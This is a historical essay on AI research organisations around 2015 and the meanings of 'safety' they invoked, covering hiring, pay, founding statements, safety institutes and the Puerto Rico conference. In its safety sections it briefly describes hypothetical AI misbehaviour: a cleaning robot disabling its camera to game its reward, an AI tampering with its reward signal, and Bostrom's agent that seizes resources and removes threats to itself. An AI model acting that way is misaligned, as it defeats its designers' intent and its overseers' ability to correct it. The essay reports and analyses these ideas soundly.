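# AI research organisations around 2015 and their claims about safety

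## What did AI research look like by 2015, and what did "safety" mean?

Around 2015, a fairly small set of organisations shaped research in artificial intelligence (AI): laboratories inside companies such as Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, the university groups from which those companies recruited, and, from December 2015, a new non-profit, OpenAI. A few small institutes outside the laboratories studied catastrophic risks and pressed the laboratories to be careful. Two of the laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind (a London company that Google bought in January 2014), presented themselves as the responsible ones. Judging that claim requires knowing what AI could do at the time, which was changing fast, and what people meant by "safety", since they used the word for at least four different things.

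### Deep learning and the rush to hire

Most of the excitement was about one technique, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, which pass numbers to one another through connections of adjustable strength, called weights. To train a network to recognise animals, researchers run it on a labelled photograph, use an algorithm called backpropagation to calculate how each weight affected the result, and adjust the weights slightly. They repeat this with many photographs, and the network learns to recognise the animals without anyone having to describe what they look like.

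Several groups had worked on the idea in the 1980s, and many researchers then concluded that networks with many layers were too hard to train. An annual competition changed their minds. Programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, using photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million labelled images. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a deep network and won by a margin too large to put down to luck. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reported that the right label was missing from the program's five best guesses for 15.3% of pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, but a single network had an error rate of about 18%, which would still have won easily. It had 60 million adjustable numbers and took five or six days to train on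 two graphics cards.

In a prologue to a later reprint, the three recall how unwelcome the approach had been. At about the time of their win, the leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun of New York University and his collaborators. The reviewers objected that it used neural networks and therefore offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Most specialists thought that someone who understood the task had to design such a system by hand. The Toronto result was strong evidence that learning worked better than hand-design, given enough data and computing power. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a year or two.

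The paper reported that results improved as the network was made larger and trained for longer, and it predicted further gains simply from faster chips and bigger datasets. Internet companies already had the data and the computers, but they were short of people who knew how to train the networks. In MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal estimated that there were about 50 deep-learning experts worldwide, many of them still graduate students.

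So companies began hiring deep-learning researchers and buying their start-ups. In March 2013, Google bought the start-up that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed the year before, according to the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013). Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had pitched Hinton the chance to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. Facebook hired LeCun. The head of Microsoft's research arm compared the salaries on offer to those of first-year professional quarterbacks. Google paid a reported $400 million or more for DeepMind, which had yet to release a product. Bengio thought the main reason was that about a dozen of DeepMind's 50 or so staff were deep-learning experts. He stayed at his university, saying that ten times the pay would not make him happier.

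Companies attracted researchers with computing power as well as money. The Conversation's 2015 essay *AI 'cheating' scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* describes how Baidu, the Chinese search company, entered the ImageNet contest hoping to demonstrate the power of its new supercomputer, a machine that a typical academic group could not have afforded. Researchers who wanted to work at the largest scale increasingly had to do so inside a company and under its rules.

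### Atari, Go and the idea of general AI

Two results from DeepMind did more to make general AI seem closer than sorting photographs did, because sorting photographs, though useful, does not look much like thinking.

DeepMind published the first in *Nature* in February 2015. Its program learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s, from nothing but the pixels on the screen, the available moves and the score. The method, reinforcement learning, has a program try actions and adjust itself towards those that bring more reward. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, stress that the same program, with the same settings, learned every game. It beat earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49, and on more than half it exceeded 75% of a professional player's level. That percentage comes from a formula:

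100 × (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On this scale, random play is rated 0% and the professional 100%. If random play earned 10 points and the professional 110, a program with 85 points would be rated 75%. The program fell well short of the professional on some games, but its generality impressed people because nobody had told it the rules of any game.

The second result was AlphaGo. Go had been hard for computers for decades, partly because a player has about 200 possible moves each turn, against about 20 in chess, which is too many for a program to search exhaustively. According to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, DeepMind trained one deep network on more than 30 million moves from expert games, then improved it and another network through thousands of games of self-play. AlphaGo combined these networks with a search method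 that samples promising lines of play. In October 2015, it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match in London. When DeepMind announced the win in January 2016, two outside experts still expected the program to lose to Lee Sedol, the strongest player of the previous decade. It beat him 4–1 in Seoul that March, which Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, called a milestone reached ten years earlier than many had predicted.

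Many people were unimpressed by these results. The essay in The Conversation, written between the two, argued that neither the ImageNet win nor the Atari program was a sign of coming superintelligent computers, because both had come from more data and computing power rather than a better understanding of intelligence. The Toronto team had seen much the same facts as a reason to expect further progress. Much of the disagreement about safety in these years goes back to that difference, since someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away will not worry much about who controls it.

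The distant goal was called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), a history of the idea, credits Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss with coining the phrase in 2002 as a book title, to distinguish the field's original ambition from "narrow" programs that solve one kind of problem. The definitions collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) show that a writer named Gubrud had already used it in 1997. Legg later co-founded DeepMind.

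In 2015 most researchers avoided the term "AGI". The journalist Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, hesitating on stage in 2010 just before he said it, even though the conference was for people who believed in the idea. Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, recalled in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project. Altman has some reason to exaggerate his early isolation, but OpenAI's founding statement fits his account, since it uses "human-level AI" and never "AGI". LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, is on record as hating the term "AGI". This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody seems to have counted how many researchers avoided the term, but it consistently suggests that DeepMind and OpenAI were unusual in making general AI the purpose of the organisation.

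The term "AGI" had no fixed meaning either. OpenAI later defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* cites press reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The lack of a fixed definition matters for any promise that takes effect once AGI exists, because somebody has to decide when that is.

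### Four harms under one word

The clearest technical account of safety from the period is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They deal with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from a badly designed system, and note that public discussion often called this "AI safety". Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. It may switch off its own camera if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or knock over a vase if it is rewarded only for speed. While still learning, it might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, and habits that worked in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor. Such accidents happen because the designer specified something other than what they wanted, or because the robot met a situation that its training had not covered.

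People were already publicly worried about AI accidents in 2015. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had made the extreme version of the argument, and a 2015 open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI came with a research agenda. The version of the agenda published in 2016 as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* includes the problem of control, which is whether the builders of a faulty system can still fix it once it is running. Amodei and colleagues thought the talk of superintelligence was unnecessary and sometimes too speculative to be useful. They wanted problems that researchers could test on the machines of the time.

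A second fear was concentration of power, with one person, company or state controlling the most capable AI. This could be dangerous even if the system worked perfectly for its owner. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its co-chair Elon Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that "we want AI to be widespread". *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, quotes the remark. Amodei and colleagues list six related topics that they leave aside, including privacy, fairness, abuse and "policy". They do not list concentration of power separately, though "policy" might include it.

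Misuse is harm that somebody intends. In July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, researchers released the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which warned that weapons able to select and attack targets without human intervention were years away rather than decades. It asked for a ban on such offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. Hassabis signed the letter, and an early tally by the Future of Life Institute (2015) recorded 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers.

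Other harms, such as privacy breaches and biased or offensive outputs, required no advance in AI. People more often called these "ethics" issues than "safety" issues. Research on them was under way by 2015. Amodei and colleagues, for example, cite a paper from that year by Julius Adebayo, Lalana Kagal and Alex Pentland on discrimination in predictive modelling. In February 2016 DeepMind set up a health division, whose planned app needed sensitive medical records to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. According to Hodson, the British information commissioner later found that one of the partner hospitals had broken the law in its handling of patient data.

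These four concerns can conflict. If the danger is monopoly, the safe course is to spread the technology widely. OpenAI's founding statement leans that way. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted on the day of the announcement, in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI wants AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's own website (2015) omits "safely", which leaves no form of the word "safe" in the statement. If the danger is instead accident or misuse, wide distribution looks reckless. The essay on the Future of Life Institute's site illustrates this with a parable in which well-meaning elites, anxious that no country should monopolise a cheap new nuclear bomb, post the instructions to every household, and the world lasts about a week.

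DeepMind's approach was nearly the opposite of OpenAI's. An unnamed source told Hodson that DeepMind had signed an agreement with Google that would put any core AGI technology it built under the control of a small ethics board. Control by a few careful people sounds safe to someone worried about accidents, but risky to someone worried about concentrated power. Each laboratory could therefore sincerely call itself the safe one and regard the other's plan as dangerous.

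### Words, commitments and conduct

Because "safety" had such a wide range of meanings, a reader can learn very little from a laboratory's use of the word. It is more useful to ask what the laboratory said, what it committed itself to, and what it did.

What a laboratory said about safety includes its founding statements, interviews, pitches to recruits and signatures on open letters. These committed it to little, but they show which harm it had in mind. Hassabis's signature on the weapons letter is one example, because it did not oblige his employer to turn down military contracts. Another is the promise in OpenAI's founding statement that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish, which would be hard to break or enforce.

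A laboratory's commitment is binding when someone else could enforce it, through a contract, a legal form such as non-profit status, or a board with veto power. The strength of the commitment depends on what triggers it, who sits on the board, and whether outsiders can read the terms.

A laboratory's conduct can be seen in its money, staff, papers and products. It can do more or less about safety than its claims and commitments suggest. A laboratory might sign a strict agreement and never invoke it, while another that promised nothing might publish good work on accidents because one of its researchers found the subject interesting.

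## Which organisations did AI research around 2015?

DeepMind and OpenAI were two small organisations among many doing AI research. By the end of 2015, at least eight large companies had AI groups, wealthy donors had set up two non-profit laboratories, and a few start-ups were trying to build general AI directly. Universities still trained almost all AI researchers. The list below gives the main organisations outside the universities. Their sizes are approximate because companies seldom separated their researchers from the engineers who built products.

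| Organisation | Began | Leader in 2015 | Funder and size | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | 2011 | Jeff Dean | Google | Make machines intelligent and improve people's lives |
| DeepMind (London) | 2010 | Demis Hassabis | Google, from 2014; about 50 staff at the sale | "Solve intelligence" |
| Facebook AI Research (FAIR) | 2013 | Yann LeCun | Facebook; about 30 scientists and 15 engineers | Understand intelligence and create intelligent machines |
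| Microsoft Research | 1991 | Harry Shum | Microsoft; about 1,000 researchers across computer science | Advance computing and feed Microsoft's products |
| IBM Watson Group | 2014 | Mike Rhodin | IBM; a $1 billion budget | Sell "cognitive computing" to businesses |
| Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab | 2014 | Andrew Ng | Baidu; a five-year plan for $300 million | Build AI that affects hundreds of millions of people |
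| Allen Institute for AI (Seattle) | 2014 | Oren Etzioni | Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft; a few dozen staff | AI for the common good |
| OpenAI (San Francisco) | December 2015 | Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs | $1 billion in pledges; nine founding technical staff | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity |
| Numenta (California) | 2005 | Jeff Hawkins | Private investors; a small company | Work out how the neocortex thinks, and copy it |
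| Vicarious (California) | 2010 | Scott Phoenix and Dileep George | Private investors; a small company | Human-level general AI |
| GoodAI (Prague) | 2014 | Marek Rosa | $10 million from Rosa | General AI, as soon as possible |

### Company laboratories

Google had two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, an economic study of AI researchers' careers, date Brain to 2011 and mention that it trained networks on clusters of roughly 16,000 processors. Brain's researchers published a good deal, but they worked close to Google's products, and their networks were used in speech recognition and photo search. DeepMind stayed in London under its own management and worked mainly on games, which it treated as test beds for general learning. The agreement that Hodson reports, with its ethics board for core AGI technology,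 concerned what DeepMind built, so as described it would not have covered a breakthrough at Brain.

Facebook started later and hired quickly. In 2013, according to Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*, Mark Zuckerberg and his executives were asking what the company would need to thrive for another ten or twenty years. Some of Facebook's engineers had been experimenting with neural networks for images. Zuckerberg was impressed, hired Marc'Aurelio Ranzato from Google Brain, and then tried to recruit LeCun, who had invented that type of network. LeCun recalled being offered near carte blanche to build the best AI laboratory in the world. He thought it needed ambitious long-term goals, freedom for its researchers and openness about their work to attract good people.

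Lever (2013), in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab*, reported the launch of Facebook's AI laboratory on 9 December 2013. LeCun stayed on at New York University (NYU) part-time. Zuckerberg travelled to that year's NeurIPS, the main annual conference on neural networks, to recruit in person, as Meta recalled on the laboratory's tenth anniversary. LeCun described the laboratory's purpose as "major advances in artificial intelligence", while Zuckerberg had told investors in October that the goal was to make sense of everything people shared on Facebook and to build more natural services.

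By 2015 FAIR had about 20 people in New York, a similar number in Menlo Park and about five in a new Paris office that worked with INRIA, the French computer-science institute. Léon Bottou, who had built neural-network simulators with LeCun in the 1980s, arrived from Microsoft Research in March 2015. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory who had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, joined as a consultant, and Rob Fergus came from NYU. Separate groups turned research into products, including a translation service with 330 million users. LeCun told Popular Science that an idea that worked could reach 1.5 billion people within a month.

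Microsoft had been doing AI research for much longer, having opened its research arm in 1991. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) counts 3,302 papers with a Microsoft author at ten top AI conferences between 2000 and 2019. Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, won the ImageNet contest in December 2015 with a 152-layer network. The lead researcher, Kaiming He, moved to Facebook in 2016.

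IBM was selling Watson to hospitals and other businesses. The system had beaten two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Amazon used machine learning heavily in its recommendations and Echo speaker, and Apple did so in its assistant Siri, but in 2015 neither had a research laboratory as well known as FAIR. Apple began to build one in 2016, when it hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a former student of Hinton's, from Carnegie Mellon University.

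Baidu was the Chinese company most visible to American researchers, partly because it had a laboratory in Silicon Valley. It founded a deep-learning institute in Beijing in 2013 and opened the Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014 under Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had helped to start Google Brain. Huawei had run an AI laboratory in Hong Kong since 2012, and Tencent opened its own AI laboratory in 2016.

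Conference papers suggest that China did more AI research than readers of the American technology press would have realised. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which tracks papers at a set of leading conferences from 2010, ranks Microsoft Research Asia first among company laboratories with 612 papers. Alibaba follows with 544, the rest of Microsoft with 407 and Tencent with 203. Meta has 98, Google 57 and Baidu 44. The order is completely different at other conferences. At NeurIPS in 2019, Google had the equivalent of 167 full papers after splitting credit among co-authors, more than twice as many as Stanford in second place, according to *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021). The first ranking is therefore not a reliable measure of each company's total AI research, since Google plainly did more than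 a tenth as much as Microsoft Research Asia. It also includes years in which Alibaba and Tencent did much more research than they had in 2015. But it does show that there was a large body of Chinese work outside the venues where DeepMind and OpenAI were competing for attention.

### Donors and start-ups

The two non-profits depended on a few rich people. Paul Allen paid for the Allen Institute for AI, whose researchers worked on problems such as getting a program to pass school science exams. OpenAI had more backers. Fortune (2015) listed Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Jessica Livingston, and two companies, Infosys and Amazon's cloud-computing arm.

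OpenAI's $1 billion was a pledge, and the amount was meant partly as a signal. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles messages from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and from OpenAI's own posts. In one, dated 22 November 2015, Musk told Greg Brockman, who was to be OpenAI's chief technology officer, that they needed a much bigger figure than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI had nine technical people at its launch and said that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years, so the pledge is a poor measure of its size.

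OpenAI was a non-profit, but it still needed the big companies' computers. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk the draft terms of a deal in which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, and OpenAI would advise Microsoft on what to deploy in its cloud.

The start-ups drew on some of the same donors. Musk, Thiel and Zuckerberg all put money into Vicarious, and Musk and Thiel had also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. Vicarious and Numenta looked to the brain for principles that they thought deep learning had missed. Numenta's founder, Jeff Hawkins, had made his money from the PalmPilot, a pocket computer, and GoodAI's founder, Marek Rosa, from video games. These companies were as open as DeepMind about wanting general AI, but they had far less money and nothing that caught the public's attention as AlphaGo did.

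### Universities, and who was leaving them

Many of the deep-learning researchers these laboratories competed to hire had trained or taught in a handful of university groups. The groups led by Geoffrey Hinton at Toronto, Yoshua Bengio at Montreal and LeCun at NYU had kept working on neural networks while they were out of fashion, with help from a Canadian public research fund. Stanford and Berkeley were strong across the whole of AI, and OpenAI recruited Andrej Karpathy from Stanford and John Schulman from Berkeley. Shane Legg trained at IDSIA, a small institute in Lugano, Switzerland, where Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on networks with memory, before he co-founded DeepMind. These university and institute groups relied mostly on public grants, existed to teach and publish, and had no corporate mission to announce.

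By 2015 universities and companies shared some of their AI researchers. Hinton divided his time between Toronto and Google, and LeCun between NYU and Facebook. Even Bengio, who had turned such companies down, spent some of his time at ApStat, a data-mining firm. Companies sometimes hired most of a group at once. According to Inside Higher Ed, Uber hired 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre in 2015, including the director, to build self-driving cars in Pittsburgh, with doubled salaries and bonuses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

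The numbers on this movement are more mixed than stories like that one suggest, and they depend heavily on who is counted.

Ahmed and Wahed examined 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer-science conferences between 2000 and 2019, and labelled a paper as a company paper if at least one author worked for a company. Before 2012, companies had about the same share of papers at AI conferences as at other computer-science conferences. After that, their share rose at AI conferences but not at the others. To estimate how much of the rise came from deep learning, Ahmed and Wahed compared each AI conference with a weighted average of non-AI conferences that had followed a similar path up to 2012. After 2012, the largest technology companies published 44 more papers per AI conference per year than this comparison predicted. Universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more, and those ranked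 201 to 300 published 14 fewer.

The method attributes to deep learning any change after 2012 that occurred at AI conferences but not elsewhere. This may overstate deep learning's effect, but the pattern is still informative. Stanford and Berkeley gained ground along with Google, while mid-ranked universities, which had neither the computers nor a company to collaborate with, lost ground.

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found 211 full or partial departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, an average of only about 14 a year. Of these, 149 were to jobs in companies and 62 were to found start-ups. At universities that tenured AI professors had left, students who graduated four to six years later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was largest when the professor worked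 on deep learning or came from a top-ten department.

Jurowetzki and colleagues tracked AI researchers' careers using the affiliations listed on their papers from 2000 to 2020. Of about 60,700 researchers observed for at least five years, 8% moved from a university to a company, 3% were in companies throughout, and the rest stayed in academia. Those who moved had roughly three times as many citations as those who stayed. At the top five institutions in a ranking of scientific research, a quarter of all job moves by AI researchers were to companies. After 2015, Google alone often hired more than a tenth of the researchers who left a leading university for industry.

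Akcigit and colleagues matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to Census records of who employed them. By their count, 68% of these researchers worked in industry in 2019, up from 48% in 2001.

One study puts about a tenth of researchers in companies at some point and another puts two-thirds there, partly because the first covers the world and the second only America. A bigger reason is probably that people publish much less after joining companies. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with similar researchers who changed universities. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year and taking out more than six times as many patents. A study that finds people through their papers will therefore miss many of them. Payroll records are the better guide to where people worked, though citation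 counts are more useful for judging which researchers the companies wanted.

The payroll figures also show that nearly half of American AI researchers already worked outside universities in 2001, contrary to the common account that AI was a university subject until Google began hiring. Hinton and LeCun moved to industry in 2013, but the larger movement came later. The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry in a given year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and into the early 2020s, and moves by younger people into big established companies jumped only after 2017. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* finds that the share of papers written jointly by universities and companies was flat from 2010 to 2017 and grew afterwards. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language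 models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The proportion with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, while the conferences grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024.

Some researchers doubt that universities were losing their AI staff to companies. Inside Higher Ed reports that a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that a distorted job market was not the reason for the shortage of AI professors. In support of this, MIT Sloan reports that the number of research faculty stayed roughly flat after 2006, which suggests that universities were not creating many new posts. But the same summary says that companies' hiring of such faculty rose eightfold, and that about 70% of people with AI doctorates now go into industry, against 20% two decades earlier. The two explanations are compatible, since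 companies could hire a growing share of potential professors while universities added few posts.

### What a researcher cost

The best evidence on pay in this period is an email Brockman sent to Musk and Altman on 21 February 2016, when OpenAI was making its first job offers since its launch. He wanted advice because rivals were offering much more than OpenAI.

OpenAI first offered each member of its founding team $175,000 a year. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers", and he proposed raising the salaries. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000, to $275,000, and asked each member to personally promise to ignore all other offers. The founding team also got 0.25% of the stock of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran, or could take a $125,000 annual bonus instead. New hires were to get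 a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 performance bonus, which they could take in Y Combinator or SpaceX stock.

Brockman then listed what he had heard about the competition:

| Person or employer | Reported pay per year |
|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba, from Facebook AI Research | About $1.25 million, a verbal offer |
| Andrew Tulloch, at Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Ian Goodfellow, at Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
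| Apple, to various people | $550,000 in cash, presumably with stock on top |
| John Schulman, from DeepMind | $250,000 all-in, perhaps negotiable to $300,000 |

These figures are one recruiter's reports, not a pay survey. Brockman got most of them from people who were negotiating with him and had reason to mention their best offer. He noted that Zaremba had no letter from Facebook. He was also asking whether to spend more, and high figures strengthened the case for doing so.

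Brockman's high figures are at least plausible. In the Census data, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, and his figures fall between the two. Pay for the top 1% of academics rose from $301,000 to $392,000 over the same period. Most people in the field earned far less. Between 2011 and 2021, average pay was about $158,000 for men and $113,000 for women in industry, and $93,000 and $77,000 in universities. The competition over salaries concerned perhaps a few dozen people. In May 2015 Altman had told Musk that they could get many of "the top ~50", which matches Bengio's estimate of how many deep-learning experts existed.

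How much pay OpenAI's recruits gave up depends on how the stock is valued. Brockman assumed that nobody could sell it for eight years and took 20% off its value for each year. On that basis, a $125,000 bonus bought stock that should eventually be worth 125,000 / 0.8⁸, or about $745,000. At the same rate, the founders' 0.25% was worth about $260,000 a year. The founding package was therefore worth between $400,000, with the cash bonus, and $535,000, with the stock. That is much less than Facebook or Google was apparently paying its top researchers, but a good deal more than DeepMind had offered Schulman, so choosing OpenAI over DeepMind on these terms did not require idealism.

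The founders knew that they were offering recruits a mission in place of higher pay. Three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman a draft of the opening paragraphs and told him that the whole point of the release was "to attract top talent". Both his draft and Altman's revision included the clause "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The published statement, as Conn reproduced it, has "the work is difficult" in place of that clause.

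OpenAI did not keep to Brockman's flat pay scale for its top staff. Musk replied to Brockman's email the next day, saying they should offer more and do whatever it took to avoid losing to DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, received more than $1.9 million from OpenAI in 2016, according to Gofman and Jin. Goodfellow joined OpenAI that spring and returned to Google within about a year. Researchers with several offers could choose an employer partly on its principles, so those principles had financial value to a laboratory. This gave every laboratory a reason to advertise its principles, though it does not mean they were insincere.

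### Who said they were building general AI

DeepMind, Vicarious and GoodAI said openly that they aimed to build general AI. Numenta talked about machine intelligence built on the principles of the brain, which is much the same goal. OpenAI was vaguer in public than in private. Its launch statement used the term "digital intelligence", and Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* interpreted the goal as making AI less narrow. But in June 2015, Altman had described the mission to Musk as "to create the first general AI" and use it for individual empowerment.

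IBM and Baidu said their research was meant to serve products or customers, and Apple and Amazon in effect said the same. Microsoft Research and the university groups gave science as their aim, though Microsoft also had its products in mind. Google Brain cited both science and products. The Allen Institute wanted to do useful research on reading and reasoning, and did not promise to build a mind. Seth Baum's 2017 report for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 45 projects working on AGI. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project in Lausanne.

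Facebook is hard to classify. It gave FAIR's original goal as understanding intelligence and making machines significantly more intelligent, and LeCun said in 2015 that he wanted a system that was "unambiguously intelligent". Apart from the label that LeCun disliked, these aims are hard to distinguish from DeepMind's aim to "solve intelligence".

LeCun and Altman differed mainly in how they expected general AI to arrive. LeCun thought it "completely impossible" that an isolated inventor would produce a working AI far ahead of everyone else. He said that even a big company could not do it alone, because the problem needed the whole research community. Altman's phrase "the first general AI" implies that one group would get there before the others and have something to decide about. If LeCun was right, no group would be in that position, and there would be little point in promising in advance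 who would be in charge.

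## Who pressed the laboratories on safety, and what did the laboratories sign?

Most of the people who pressed the laboratories on safety worked at four small institutes, none of which built AI products. They had ties to the laboratories' founders. Jaan Tallinn, for example, an engineer who made his money from Skype, co-founded two of the institutes, donated to the other two, and had invested in DeepMind.

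| Institute | Began | Founders | Aim in 2015 | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Berkeley | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors | Mathematical research to make smarter-than-human AI beneficial | $1.24 million raised in 2014, $1.58 million in 2015 |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | "Big-picture questions for human civilization" | About £700,000 in 2013 |
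| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees and Tallinn | Study and reduce risks of human extinction | New, no figure |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI), Boston | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Tallinn and three others | Reduce such risks, especially from human-level AI | All volunteers, no figure |

Most of these figures come from *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a survey by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, which put MIRI and FHI at about $1 million a year each. MIRI's 2014 income was slightly less than Facebook had reportedly offered Wojciech Zaremba for one year's work. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) records that its research team grew from three people to six in 2015, and that Peter Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind, stopped giving MIRI money.

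MIRI began as the Singularity Institute and ran the Singularity Summit, where Hassabis had hesitated over the term "AGI" in 2010. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI sold the conference in 2012 and concentrated on research. Much of that research was closer to logic than to the laboratories' work. One problem was how a reasoner should assign probabilities to facts it could calculate but has not, such as whether 8 and 3 turn up equally often among the digits of π. MIRI thought that a theory of safe, highly capable machines would have to solve this problem. Outsiders found the work hard to judge. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project that grew out of GiveWell, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research.

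### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than MIRI's papers to bring these worries into the laboratories. He argued that machines might go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, so one system could become more powerful than everyone else. He also argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so nobody should assume that such a system would care about people. Almost any goal would also give it reason to gather resources and remove threats to itself. In his best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into paperclips. It understands that nobody wanted this, but it is pursuing the goal its makers gave it.

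GiveWell's staff found the argument speculative but plausible enough to justify preparing, and they listed several ways it might fail. Chess programs took decades to get from strong amateur or minor professional level to beating every human, so progress to superhuman ability might be slow. Powerful AI might first arrive as a tool that analyses data and suggests experiments, rather than as an agent that acts on its own plans. An AI might also tamper with its own reward signal instead of acting on the outside world. These objections make the paperclip scenario less likely, but they do not show that a capable agent with a badly chosen goal would be safe.

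They also noticed that MIRI and FHI had paid much less attention to governments using advanced AI for war or social control. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to GiveWell and later the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, suggested that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks.

Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's co-chairs, both recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Musk did so on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that the book was the best thing he had seen on the subject. Shane Legg at DeepMind already knew the subject from his doctoral research on theoretical models of superintelligent machines.

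### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute brought the two groups together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind on the scientific organising committee, along with Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Tallinn, CSER and the institute provided the money and organisation.

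Google had far more people at the conference than any other company. The Future of Life Institute's booklet, *The Future of AI*, has biographies of four people from DeepMind (Hassabis, Legg, Mustafa Suleyman and Laurent Orseau) and seven from the rest of Google. One of the seven was Ilya Sutskever, who left for OpenAI before the end of the year. Four others worked in law, policy, communications or social projects, including Google's general counsel, Kent Walker. Both founders of Vicarious came. The booklet lists nobody from Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Baidu, Apple or Amazon. Horvitz and Norvig appear neither in the booklet nor in the caption to the group photograph, so they may have helped to plan the conference without attending.

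The programme covered economics and law as well as the far future. On the Sunday morning Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, spoke in a session on how and when people might create human-level AI. In the afternoon Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, and Legg and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. The organisers kept reporters out and barred participants from sharing anyone's statements without permission. Most speakers later posted their slides, but the programme links to none from Hassabis or Musk. The confidentiality rule probably made people franker, but it also means that outsiders cannot check what Hassabis told an audience worried about his work.

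### The open letter

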